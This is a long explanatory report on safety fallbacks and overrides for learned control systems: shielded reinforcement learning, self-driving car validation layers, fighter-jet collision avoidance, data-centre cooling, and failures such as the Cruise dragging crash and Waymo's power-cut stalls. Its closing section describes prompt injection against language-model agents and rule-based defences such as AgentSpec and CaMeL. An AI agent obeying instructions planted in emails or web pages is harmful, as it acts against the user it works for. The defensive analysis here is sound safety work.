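V*(s) − Q*(s, fallback's action)

where V* is the highest return possible from state s, and Q* is the highest return possible after the fallback has acted for one step. Their measure averages this loss over all the states the system visits, counting zero wherever the fallback doesn't act. If a robot's fallback acts on 5% of steps and each of those steps costs 2 points, the recovery regret is 0.1.

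The DMPS method uses the simple fallback to check whether actions are safe. When the check rejects an action, a planner searches five steps ahead for a sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible, using the learned policy's own value estimates for what comes later. The simple fallback must still be able to make the system safe from every state in the sequence. If the planner finds no such sequence, the simple fallback acts.

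Training records the rejected action with a large penalty and the planned action with its actual reward, so the policy can learn a way around the obstacle instead of only learning that it must stop.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, if the planner can search without limit, recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a short plan of five steps reduces the bound by only 5%, so the case for DMPS rests mainly on the experiments.

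The experiments compared DMPS and the simple fallback with three methods that only discourage violations through penalties or constraints. The table shows six of the 13 simulated tasks, with results averaged over five random seeds. The numbers in brackets are shield calls per episode for the first two methods and violations per episode for the third column.

| Task | Simple fallback | DMPS | Highest return without a shield |
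|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 22.7 (0) | 22.7 (0) | 22.7 (0) |
| Fixed obstacle | 8.6 (0) | 32.7 (0) | 32.9 (0) |
| Second fixed obstacle | −1.8 (0) | 20.2 (0) | 34.1 (6.4) |
| Car on a hill | 85.1 (0) | 81.2 (0) | 9.6 (2.0) |
| Moving obstacles | −1.3 (144) | 13.2 (9) | −4.2 (3.6) |
| Two thick rotating gates | −0.9 (240) | 13.0 (24) | −2.8 (6.5) |

Across eight tasks with moving objects, some with a robot that could accelerate in any direction and others with a wheeled robot, DMPS averaged about 21 shield calls per episode and a return of 11.9, compared with 90 calls and 7.3 for the simple fallback. At the rotating gates, the simple fallback kept pushing the robot back outside. As training made the policy head more directly for the goal, shield calls often rose with the simple fallback but fell with DMPS.

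DMPS needs an exact, deterministic model. When the shield intervened, planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per step, too slow for a robot that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to help.

### When the override cost return and when it raised it

The override did not reduce return on the road task. The simple fallback, DMPS and all three unshielded methods had the same return, and neither the simple fallback nor DMPS had to intervene. An override should also leave return unchanged on other tasks where the best way to do the task stays well inside the recoverable region.

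The simple fallback lowered return at the fixed obstacles, even though the shield no longer called it there by the end of training. Results at the first obstacle varied so much that one of the five training runs probably went badly wrong. The lasting harm came from what the policy had learned, or failed to learn, while the shield was active. Counting interventions after training would have missed this loss, because finding it requires training a comparison policy without the override.

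At the second obstacle, even DMPS earned much less than the best unshielded method, which had 6.4 violations per episode. Another unshielded method earned 33.0 with 0.9 violations. Some of DMPS's shortfall may come from never breaking the rule, but its results also varied widely between runs, so poor learning probably explains some of it.

DMPS raised return in every task with moving objects, where all three unshielded methods had negative returns. These methods penalized violations so harshly that their policies learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. With a shield, the policy can approach the goal without risking a crash. But Banerjee and colleagues did not test ordinary reinforcement learning without safety penalties, which might have achieved higher returns while crashing more often.

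An override can also raise return when the fallback is better than the learned policy at part of the task, as CALF-Wrapper's results with well-trained policies suggest. A fallback that can only stop doesn't raise return this way, except in tasks where stopping is close to the best action.

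## Fallbacks in cars, aircraft and cooling plants

Most of the results so far come from simulators and laboratory robots. Makers of cars, aircraft and cooling plants also use overrides and fallbacks, but they publish far less about how often an override acts or how much it reduces performance.

### Two driving systems in one Mercedes-Benz

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has two sets of driving software, or stacks, between its sensors and its controls, both supplied by NVIDIA. An end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, and a classical safety stack runs beside it. In the end-to-end stack, one learned model turns sensor data into a planned path, without separate hand-designed stages for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning.

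The technology writer Ksenia Se rode in the car in San Francisco with Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business. She illustrates the classical stack's role with a ban on turning right at a red light. The learned model might detect a gap in traffic and propose the turn, but the classical stack would block it.

Accounts differ on how the car chooses between the stacks. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) seems to show the same arrangement. It includes anomaly and uncertainty signals and a set of guardrails, and the result is either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. In Se's example, however, the classical stack blocks one manoeuvre regardless of the model's confidence. RoboHorizon's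 *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports second-hand that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's.

These three rules would catch different mistakes. Suppose the model overlooks the sign and is 99% confident that it may turn. An evaluator that considers only confidence would let the car turn, while a veto based on the sign would stop it. A mattress on the road breaks no traffic rule, so the car would need a collision check or a drop in the model's confidence to catch that hazard. If the car scores paths on safety and comfort together, a comfortable path could outscore a safer one unless a separate safety test comes first. NVIDIA may well use all three rules, but none of these accounts explains which one prevails when they conflict, or how often each stack drives.

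The classical stack is probably not entirely hand-written either. NVIDIA's safety report describes perception software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once. A rule such as "stop for pedestrians" can be short and readable, but it works only if a network has detected the pedestrian.

The CLA's final fallback is the driver. The car offers Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible throughout, and NVIDIA's safety report describes handing control back to the driver after a failure. At Levels 3 and 4, the report requires the car to keep operating safely and reach a "minimal-risk condition" by itself, such as a safe stop. This is much harder, and stopping is not always enough, as a Cruise robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian in 2023 and a San Francisco power cut in 2025 showed.

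Se noticed some needless braking, brief hesitation and excessive politeness towards other drivers. A cautious safety stack or a cautious learned model could cause all of these, and Se doesn't attribute them to either one.

### Waymo's checker is partly learned

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the car has to handle a bad plan by itself. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes a separate validation layer that checks every path the learned driver proposes against hard physical limits and traffic law. The layer rejects any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This makes it closer to a shield than to a Simplex monitor, although the account doesn't explain what the car does instead.

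Waymo calls this layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. The limits may be fixed, but the component that decides whether a path respects them is at least partly learned. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a rigid rule would block the correct action, while a learned checker might recognise the exception. But as with all learned triggers, nobody can prove that it will catch every danger. Waymo doesn't explain which of the layer's decisions rest on fixed calculations and which on learned judgement.

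Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains what makes checking possible while the car is moving. Parts of the learned model exchange information as long lists of numbers with no readable meaning, but the model also produces a structured description of the scene, with objects, their properties and the road layout. A program can use this description to calculate whether a proposed path runs through an object, which it couldn't do with the raw numbers.

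The same account gives reason to doubt that the checker is fully independent. In Waymo's underlying model, a single component generates both the car's possible paths and the signals for validating them. If the software in the car works the same way and that component misses a cyclist, the checker could miss the cyclist too. Waymo does combine cameras, lidar and radar, so the system may still detect objects when one type of sensor fails.

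### Why some companies prefer end-to-end learning

Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end route. It also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Thirumalai gave no crash rates for the two designs, so others cannot check his claim, which is informed but comes from a competitor.

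Tesla's main argument is that people can't write down how to drive well. According to the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, one network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that human values are easier to learn from data than to put into code. One of his examples is a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. He also argued that perception, prediction and planning have no well-defined boundaries, so engineers lose information when they divide the task that way.

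Wayve emphasises scale, arguing that a system that learns from data can move to new cities and types of car without detailed maps or rules written for each place. Waabi, which develops software for driverless lorries, also calls its system end-to-end, but describes it as interpretable and verifiable and criticises black-box models. Its position is therefore closer to Waymo's than the term "end-to-end" suggests.

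These are good arguments against writing the whole driving policy by hand. They are weaker against a hand-written veto, because engineers can forbid paths that go through a pedestrian without specifying how to get around a double-parked van. They become somewhat stronger again when the veto needs judgement, for example about how close a car may pass to a wobbling cyclist. A strict limit would produce many false alarms, and a loose one would add little protection.

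### What Waymo's crash figures can show

Waymo has the most public evidence of any of these companies. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In a September 2026 statement, Waymo put the difference at 841 fewer injury crashes.

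The human rate includes an estimate of crashes not reported to police, about 32% of all injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage about 74%, so the correction alone can't explain the result. Waymo acknowledges other limits, including that the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

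A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's robotaxis had fewer reported crashes than human drivers. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) attributes the 68% figure to the institute, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The percentage is lower than Waymo's own, but the study covers fewer miles and includes crashes without injuries.

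All these figures compare the whole system with human drivers. The cars have better sensors than people, and alcohol and phones don't impair their driving. The learned driver may account for most of the improvement. The totals don't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented, or whether it caused any.

The breakdown by type of crash doesn't settle this either. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A checker that brakes needlessly could cause a car to be hit from behind, so the pattern is worth investigating. But careful driving could produce the same pattern by eliminating most other kinds of crash, and the published categories don't show whether the Waymo car hit the other vehicle or was hit by it.

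Waymo could measure the effect of the validation layer alone by replaying its logged trips in a simulator with the layer switched off, and comparing crashes, journey times and hard braking. It already has a simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car, though the result would depend on how realistic that simulator is.

### An override that saves fighter pilots

A better-documented override, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path would barely clear the ground, the autopilot flies it and then returns control to the pilot.

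This is the same test that a Simplex monitor makes, with a single fixed manoeuvre as the fallback. Suppose an F-16 dives at 30° and 250 m/s over flat ground, so it loses 125 m of height every second. A 5 g pull-up follows a curve with a radius of about 1,600 m, and the aircraft loses roughly 210 m before it levels out. If it first needs a second to roll upright, the whole escape takes about 340 m. The system has to start the escape at that height, plus a margin for errors in the map and in the aircraft's position.

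The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. Avoiding harm comes first because an automatic pull-up at the wrong moment could kill a pilot who was in no danger, so the system stays passive when its data seem unreliable. It also has to allow low flying, diving attacks and landings. If the system in the example acted two seconds earlier, it would take over at about 590 m, where a pilot might be diving on purpose. Pilots who often experienced such nuisance activations would probably switch the system off.

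By 2019, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. In a 2016 case, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived at high speed with its afterburner on until the system pulled it up. Such cases show what the override itself achieves better than Waymo's totals do, because a recording shows the dive, the activation and the recovery. They don't show how many crashes the system missed or how many activations were unnecessary. The system's task is also narrow, because the terrain map it uses doesn't include other aircraft.

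#### What carries over to a learned policy

The prediction applies equally to a learned policy, because it depends on the aircraft's motion and not on who is flying. Doing no harm matters just as much. The second priority means something different, because a learned policy doesn't get annoyed or switch off its override. A false alarm therefore only reduces performance, and engineers can use a larger margin than pilots would accept.

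But a learned policy may need rescuing much more often than a pilot. Suppose the recovery fails once in every 1,000 activations. It would then fail once in 10 million flying hours if a pilot triggers it once every 10,000 hours, but once in 1,000 hours if a learned policy triggers it every hour. Engineers could therefore learn little from the pilots' good record about how safe the recovery is with a learned policy. A trained pilot is also unlikely to repeat the same dive straight after a rescue, whereas a learned policy in the same state could well do so. A policy that trained with the recovery active may also have come to depend on it.

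DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that learned policies had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but a small number of test flights can't establish a low failure rate.

### A standard for run-time assurance

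Aviation also has a standard for designs such as Simplex, which are known in aviation as run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the standard, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft in general. It allows for more than one recovery function.

The standard gives engineers and regulators a common vocabulary, but the manufacturer still has to establish the recoverable region for a particular aircraft.

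### Cooling plants, where the old controller is the fallback

A fallback suits data centre cooling much better than it suits flying. Temperatures change over minutes, and the plant already has a rule-based controller that has kept the servers cool for years. Operators can return to it at almost any time without an emergency manoeuvre.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a learned system's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Human operators decided whether to follow them. Their *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints.

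That choice goes through several checks before it reaches the pumps and fans. The AI system estimates its own uncertainty and discards low-confidence actions. It checks the rest against constraints the operators wrote, and the plant's local control system then checks the instructions again. If anything goes wrong, or an operator decides to leave AI control, the plant returns to its ordinary rules. The handover is gradual because a sudden change in the pumps and fans could itself cause problems.

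DeepMind and Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the plant could have used, and acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings for reliability. Savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% after some months, as the system collected more data. The earlier 40% figure is a maximum, the 30% is an average, and the two systems worked differently, so the gap between the figures doesn't show how much the narrower range reduced savings. That reduction remains unknown because nobody published the savings that the system would have made with wider limits.

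Most later results are lower. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru, Voicu and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. Meta reported in 2024 that a policy trained in a simulator had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot region. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained on recorded data saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy during 2,000 hours of testing in a working data centre, without breaking any safety or operating limit.

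These percentages compare the learned policy with whatever controller the site had before, so a badly tuned old controller makes the savings look larger. They also apply only to cooling, or to part of it. If cooling takes 10% of a site's electricity, a 30% saving on cooling reduces the total by 3%. Still, a learned policy can evidently save a useful amount of energy here while staying within conservative limits, and a plant that already owns a fallback controller can keep it at little cost.

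### What EU law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is optional. The article doesn't require a hand-written controller, a proof or a minimum level of performance.

The EU AI Act also leaves cars and civil aircraft mainly to their own safety legislation, which the EU has to update with the Act's requirements in mind, and it exempts military systems. A data centre controller could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. One that only saves energy might not, particularly if separate equipment protects the servers from overheating.

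The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies should therefore take their deadline from the current consolidated text.

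## How fallbacks themselves fail

The best documented failures of fallbacks come from road vehicles, because American regulators require companies to report crashes and publish many of the regulators' own findings. In the two most prominent cases, the fallback largely worked as designed but met a situation its engineers hadn't planned for.

### The wrong manoeuvre for the situation

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The measurements come from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

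Pulling over was one of the taxi's fallbacks. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the software stayed in place or left the traffic lane after a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where its rules allowed it to stay, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong.

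*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examines a crash in which a robotaxi tried to reach a "minimal-risk condition" by pulling over while somebody was under the car. Koopman points out that the term overstates how safe this condition is. The industry definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky option. The manoeuvre used to reach that state can also be dangerous, as pulling over was here, although it is safe in most situations on a city street.

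A car that stays in its lane after a collision can obstruct traffic or be hit from behind, but pulling over can drag a trapped person, which is far worse. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving because the public had criticised its taxis for blocking streets. If engineers consider dragging a person 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, pulling over makes sense only when the chance that somebody is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. That is hard to establish just after the car has hit something that may have been a person.

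Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote assistants were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then. In a second article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

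Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and changed the software that chooses the response. With the update, it reported, the taxi would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall report doesn't set out the new rule, so it's unclear whether the update made the car better at locating an impact or simply less willing to move after one. Cruise has since closed, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on the case notes, so the new version has no long record in service. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator.)

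The taxi's emergency stop was a simpler fallback and would have done better here. After a possible impact with a person, a car should stay still until someone or an independent sensor confirms that it is safe to move. This default needs exceptions, such as when the car is on a railway line or on fire. Each exception makes the fallback depend on another judgement that can be wrong, so the list should be short.

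### Everyone falls back at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until the answer comes. The fallback here is a person instead of a controller, so the car depends on that person being free.

The fallback for dark traffic signals worked for most of the day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them. In a later filing, Waymo (2026) says that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

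Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of those stops. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, which SFMTA (2026) filed with the state regulator, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency believes its staff were too busy with the emergency to record all the problems.

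#### Why the queue grew so quickly

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). One assistant for 43 cars can be enough if the cars rarely need help and need it at different times. Outsiders can't check how much spare capacity that leaves, because none of the seven companies in a Senate inquiry disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

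Suppose 800 cars share 40 assistants, who each answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help after every two hours of driving, the assistants receive about seven requests a minute and answer at once. In a power cut, each car might ask after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only 40 requests a minute, enough to keep 400 cars moving, so the queue grows until the other 400 are stopped, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer.

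Doubling the number of assistants would almost clear this queue, as would software that reduced each car's requests to one per 30 minutes of driving. The order in which assistants answer requests also matters, because some stopped cars block others. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and suspects that poor systems for sorting requests can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

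Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions with less confirmation. This removes some human checks in the conditions they were meant for, but Waymo argues that it introduced those checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller. It also added an alert for sudden surges in requests and, according to SFCTA, a system for prioritizing problems.

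The change for power cuts doesn't help with other events that affect many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. In November 2026, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

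Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That description seems to fit the staff shortage, but the software also left a car with nothing useful to do while it waited. Smith has argued for years that stopping in a live traffic lane shouldn't automatically count as reaching a minimal-risk condition.

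Companies should therefore give a shared fallback enough capacity for the worst event that could affect the whole fleet, and let each car act acceptably on its own if no answer comes in time. SFMTA makes the related demand that emergency plans grow with the fleet. A more capable fallback, such as one that could clear the junction and park without help, would have done better in the power cut.

The advice to wait for a person after a collision still holds. A car at a dark signal hasn't hit anybody, so moving it carries much less risk. Collisions are also rare and mostly happen one at a time, so the remote staff should be free to answer, though an earthquake could be an exception.

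### When the fallback shares the learned policy's mistakes

The Cruise collision is also a well-documented case of a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a system and its backup. The software that chose the response after the impact had no independent data about the car's surroundings, so it worked out where the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects that the driving software had recorded just before.

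Those positions were wrong because the taxi's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors that this lookup relied on, leaving only her raised leg in view. The driving software had been losing and regaining track of her since the first car hit her. The same gap in perception slowed the taxi's reaction and then led its fallback to place her at the side of the taxi.

Cruise's engineers had guarded against one error that could affect both the driving software and its fallback. The fallback treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so it didn't matter that the driving software no longer recognised the woman as a pedestrian. But the engineers hadn't protected the fallback from an error in her position or from the mistake in the map.

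Her body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. The software registered this as a malfunction and ordered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, but it never detected that a person was under the car. Koopman notes that without that stop, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Running over the woman triggered the car's anti-lock brakes 0.23 seconds after the impact, about 1.6 seconds before the car moved off. Hard braking alone can also trigger them, but together with a detected collision, their activation could have been reason enough for the car to stay stopped.

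The failures during the power cut had a different kind of shared cause. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars also slowed the hotline that emergency services use to get a car moved. The backup for a stuck car was least available when many cars were stuck. Checking only for shared sensors would not have revealed this, so engineers also have to look for shared staff, communication links and power supplies.

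A fallback should have at least one source of evidence that the learned policy doesn't use, preferably one that works differently, such as wheel sensors if the policy uses lidar. Waymo's validation layer may lack this independence if it shares a component with the driver it checks. Simple fallbacks have an advantage because they need less information. An emergency stop doesn't require locating the victim or the edge of the lane, so neither error could have affected it once it had started. A more capable fallback could also have worked, but only with better sensing, such as a camera under the car.

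### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking is a fallback for human drivers. Most drivers seldom need it, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a car needs it once in 100,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, driving that far takes about 3,300 hours, and a system that checks the road ten times a second makes about 120 million decisions in that time. If it wrongly brakes once in 100 million decisions, it brakes without cause slightly more often than it brakes for a real danger.

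NHTSA has investigated several such systems. The table combines figures from AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*, Insurance Journal's (2025) report on a second Honda investigation, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on Daimler lorries.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Complaints or reports | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two best-selling Honda models | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | 112 reports |
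| Honda Insight and Passport | Not given | 106 | 3 | 2 |
| Daimler lorries, 2017–2022 | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 reports, and one of a death |

That is roughly one complaint for every 2,300 Hondas in the first investigation and one report for every 720 lorries. The two rates aren't comparable, because lorries cover more miles and companies may report faults more consistently than private owners do. The malfunctions are also unconfirmed, and Honda suggested that some customers may have misunderstood the braking system. On the other hand, many drivers probably never report a brief, harmless activation.

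The harm from a false activation depends heavily on how long it lasts. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², half a second of braking slows a vehicle by about 6 mph, and three seconds by 34 mph. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of its false activations are very short and slow the lorry by 5 mph. A system that keeps checking and releases the brakes quickly can therefore prevent much of the harm, although the reported crashes show that this doesn't always happen.

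Driverless cars can also cause harm by stopping abruptly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) on Cruise covers 7,632 hard-braking events, many of which may have been justified. Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes after braking hard, and four of these caused injuries. NHTSA also reviewed cases in which the cars had become immobilised and found no crashes or injuries, but those counts wouldn't include harms such as a delayed ambulance.

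#### Testing a fallback that seldom runs

False alarms show up in ordinary driving, but a fallback that responds badly to a rare emergency may give no warning. Cruise estimated that the fault in its pull-over software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the accident. They would have needed to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing even one such collision.

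Neither Cruise nor Waymo had tested its fallback in the conditions under which it later failed. After the collision, Cruise estimated the risk in about three weeks by searching its past driving data and simulating similar crashes. It could have run such simulations before the accident if someone had thought of a person lying low in front of the car. Waymo had used its confirmation requests during real power cuts, and they worked well, but those power cuts were smaller.

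A fallback seldom runs in normal operation, so engineers have to make it run far more often. They can start simulations from states in which a handover is likely, including those where a sensor or the map is wrong. They can also run emergency-braking software in ordinary traffic without letting it apply the brakes, record every moment when it would have braked, and replay those moments to find the false alarms.

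For emergency braking, a more capable detector would help more than a simpler one, since the braking is already simple. But a newer version isn't necessarily better. NHTSA found that three versions of Daimler's own system had similar failure rates, while a different system on the same lorries drew significantly fewer claims. NHTSA didn't explain the difference.

Despite false alarms, regulators haven't given up this fallback. In May 2024, a year after it began investigating the Daimler lorries, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The original deadline is September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left it uncertain when, or in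 what form, the rule will take effect.

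## Hand-written rules around language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and lets it decide what to do next. A command might send an email, edit a file, transfer money or direct a robot. The model is the learned policy, and each command is an action.

Engineers lack most of what they need to build a Simplex monitor for a language-model agent. They can calculate how far a robot travels while braking, but they have no equations for what happens after an agent emails a customer, so they can't compute a recoverable region. They usually can't write a simple controller that finishes the task either, because people mostly use agents for tasks that are hard to reduce to rules. The fallback can only refuse an action, stop the agent, undo its work or ask a person.

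When a rule blocks an agent's action, stopping, undoing earlier steps and asking a person can each go wrong. If an agent takes a shop's website offline for an update and a rule then blocks the command that installs the new version, stopping there leaves the site offline. Undoing works for a file with a saved copy, but not for an email that somebody has already read. Asking a person helps only if that person is available and checks the request properly.

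### How AgentSpec checks an action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules for agents. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user.

When the model proposes an action, AgentSpec finds the rules with a matching trigger and tests their conditions before the action runs. If all of a rule's conditions hold, AgentSpec carries out the rule's response. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead. Rules can also trigger when the agent's surroundings change or when the agent finishes its task.

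When an agent breaks a rule, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user for permission, run an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it propose something else. The last option returns the choice to the learned policy.

In one test, an agent controlled a household robot. It carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds.

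The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The result therefore shows that AgentSpec can express rules against known hazards, but not that engineers would think of the right rules in advance. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. Such a list is cautious, because the robot can't water a new kind of plant until somebody adds that plant to the list.

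In another test, a coding agent received risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers judged 58 of those, or 17%, to be harmless. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work, where dangerous programs are rarer.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs, but some were crude. One banned pouring altogether, and another made a car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

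### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Some harmful actions look ordinary, such as those an agent may take when it follows instructions planted in a web page or email as if they came from the user. This attack is called prompt injection. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what text from such sources can influence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

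One language model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a complete plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads emails and documents and returns only pieces of data, such as an address. An ordinary program carries out the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a hand-written policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call. Text planted in an email or document can therefore put a wrong address into the plan but can't add a step, and the policy can block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source.

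Like the Simplex proof, this argument doesn't depend on how well the models behave. The drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites a published result in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, add that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

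Later tests found much lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, completed 59. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed 31% of tasks overall but none for three agents that handled GitHub, shopping and daily-life tasks, because it could not plan those tasks completely in advance.

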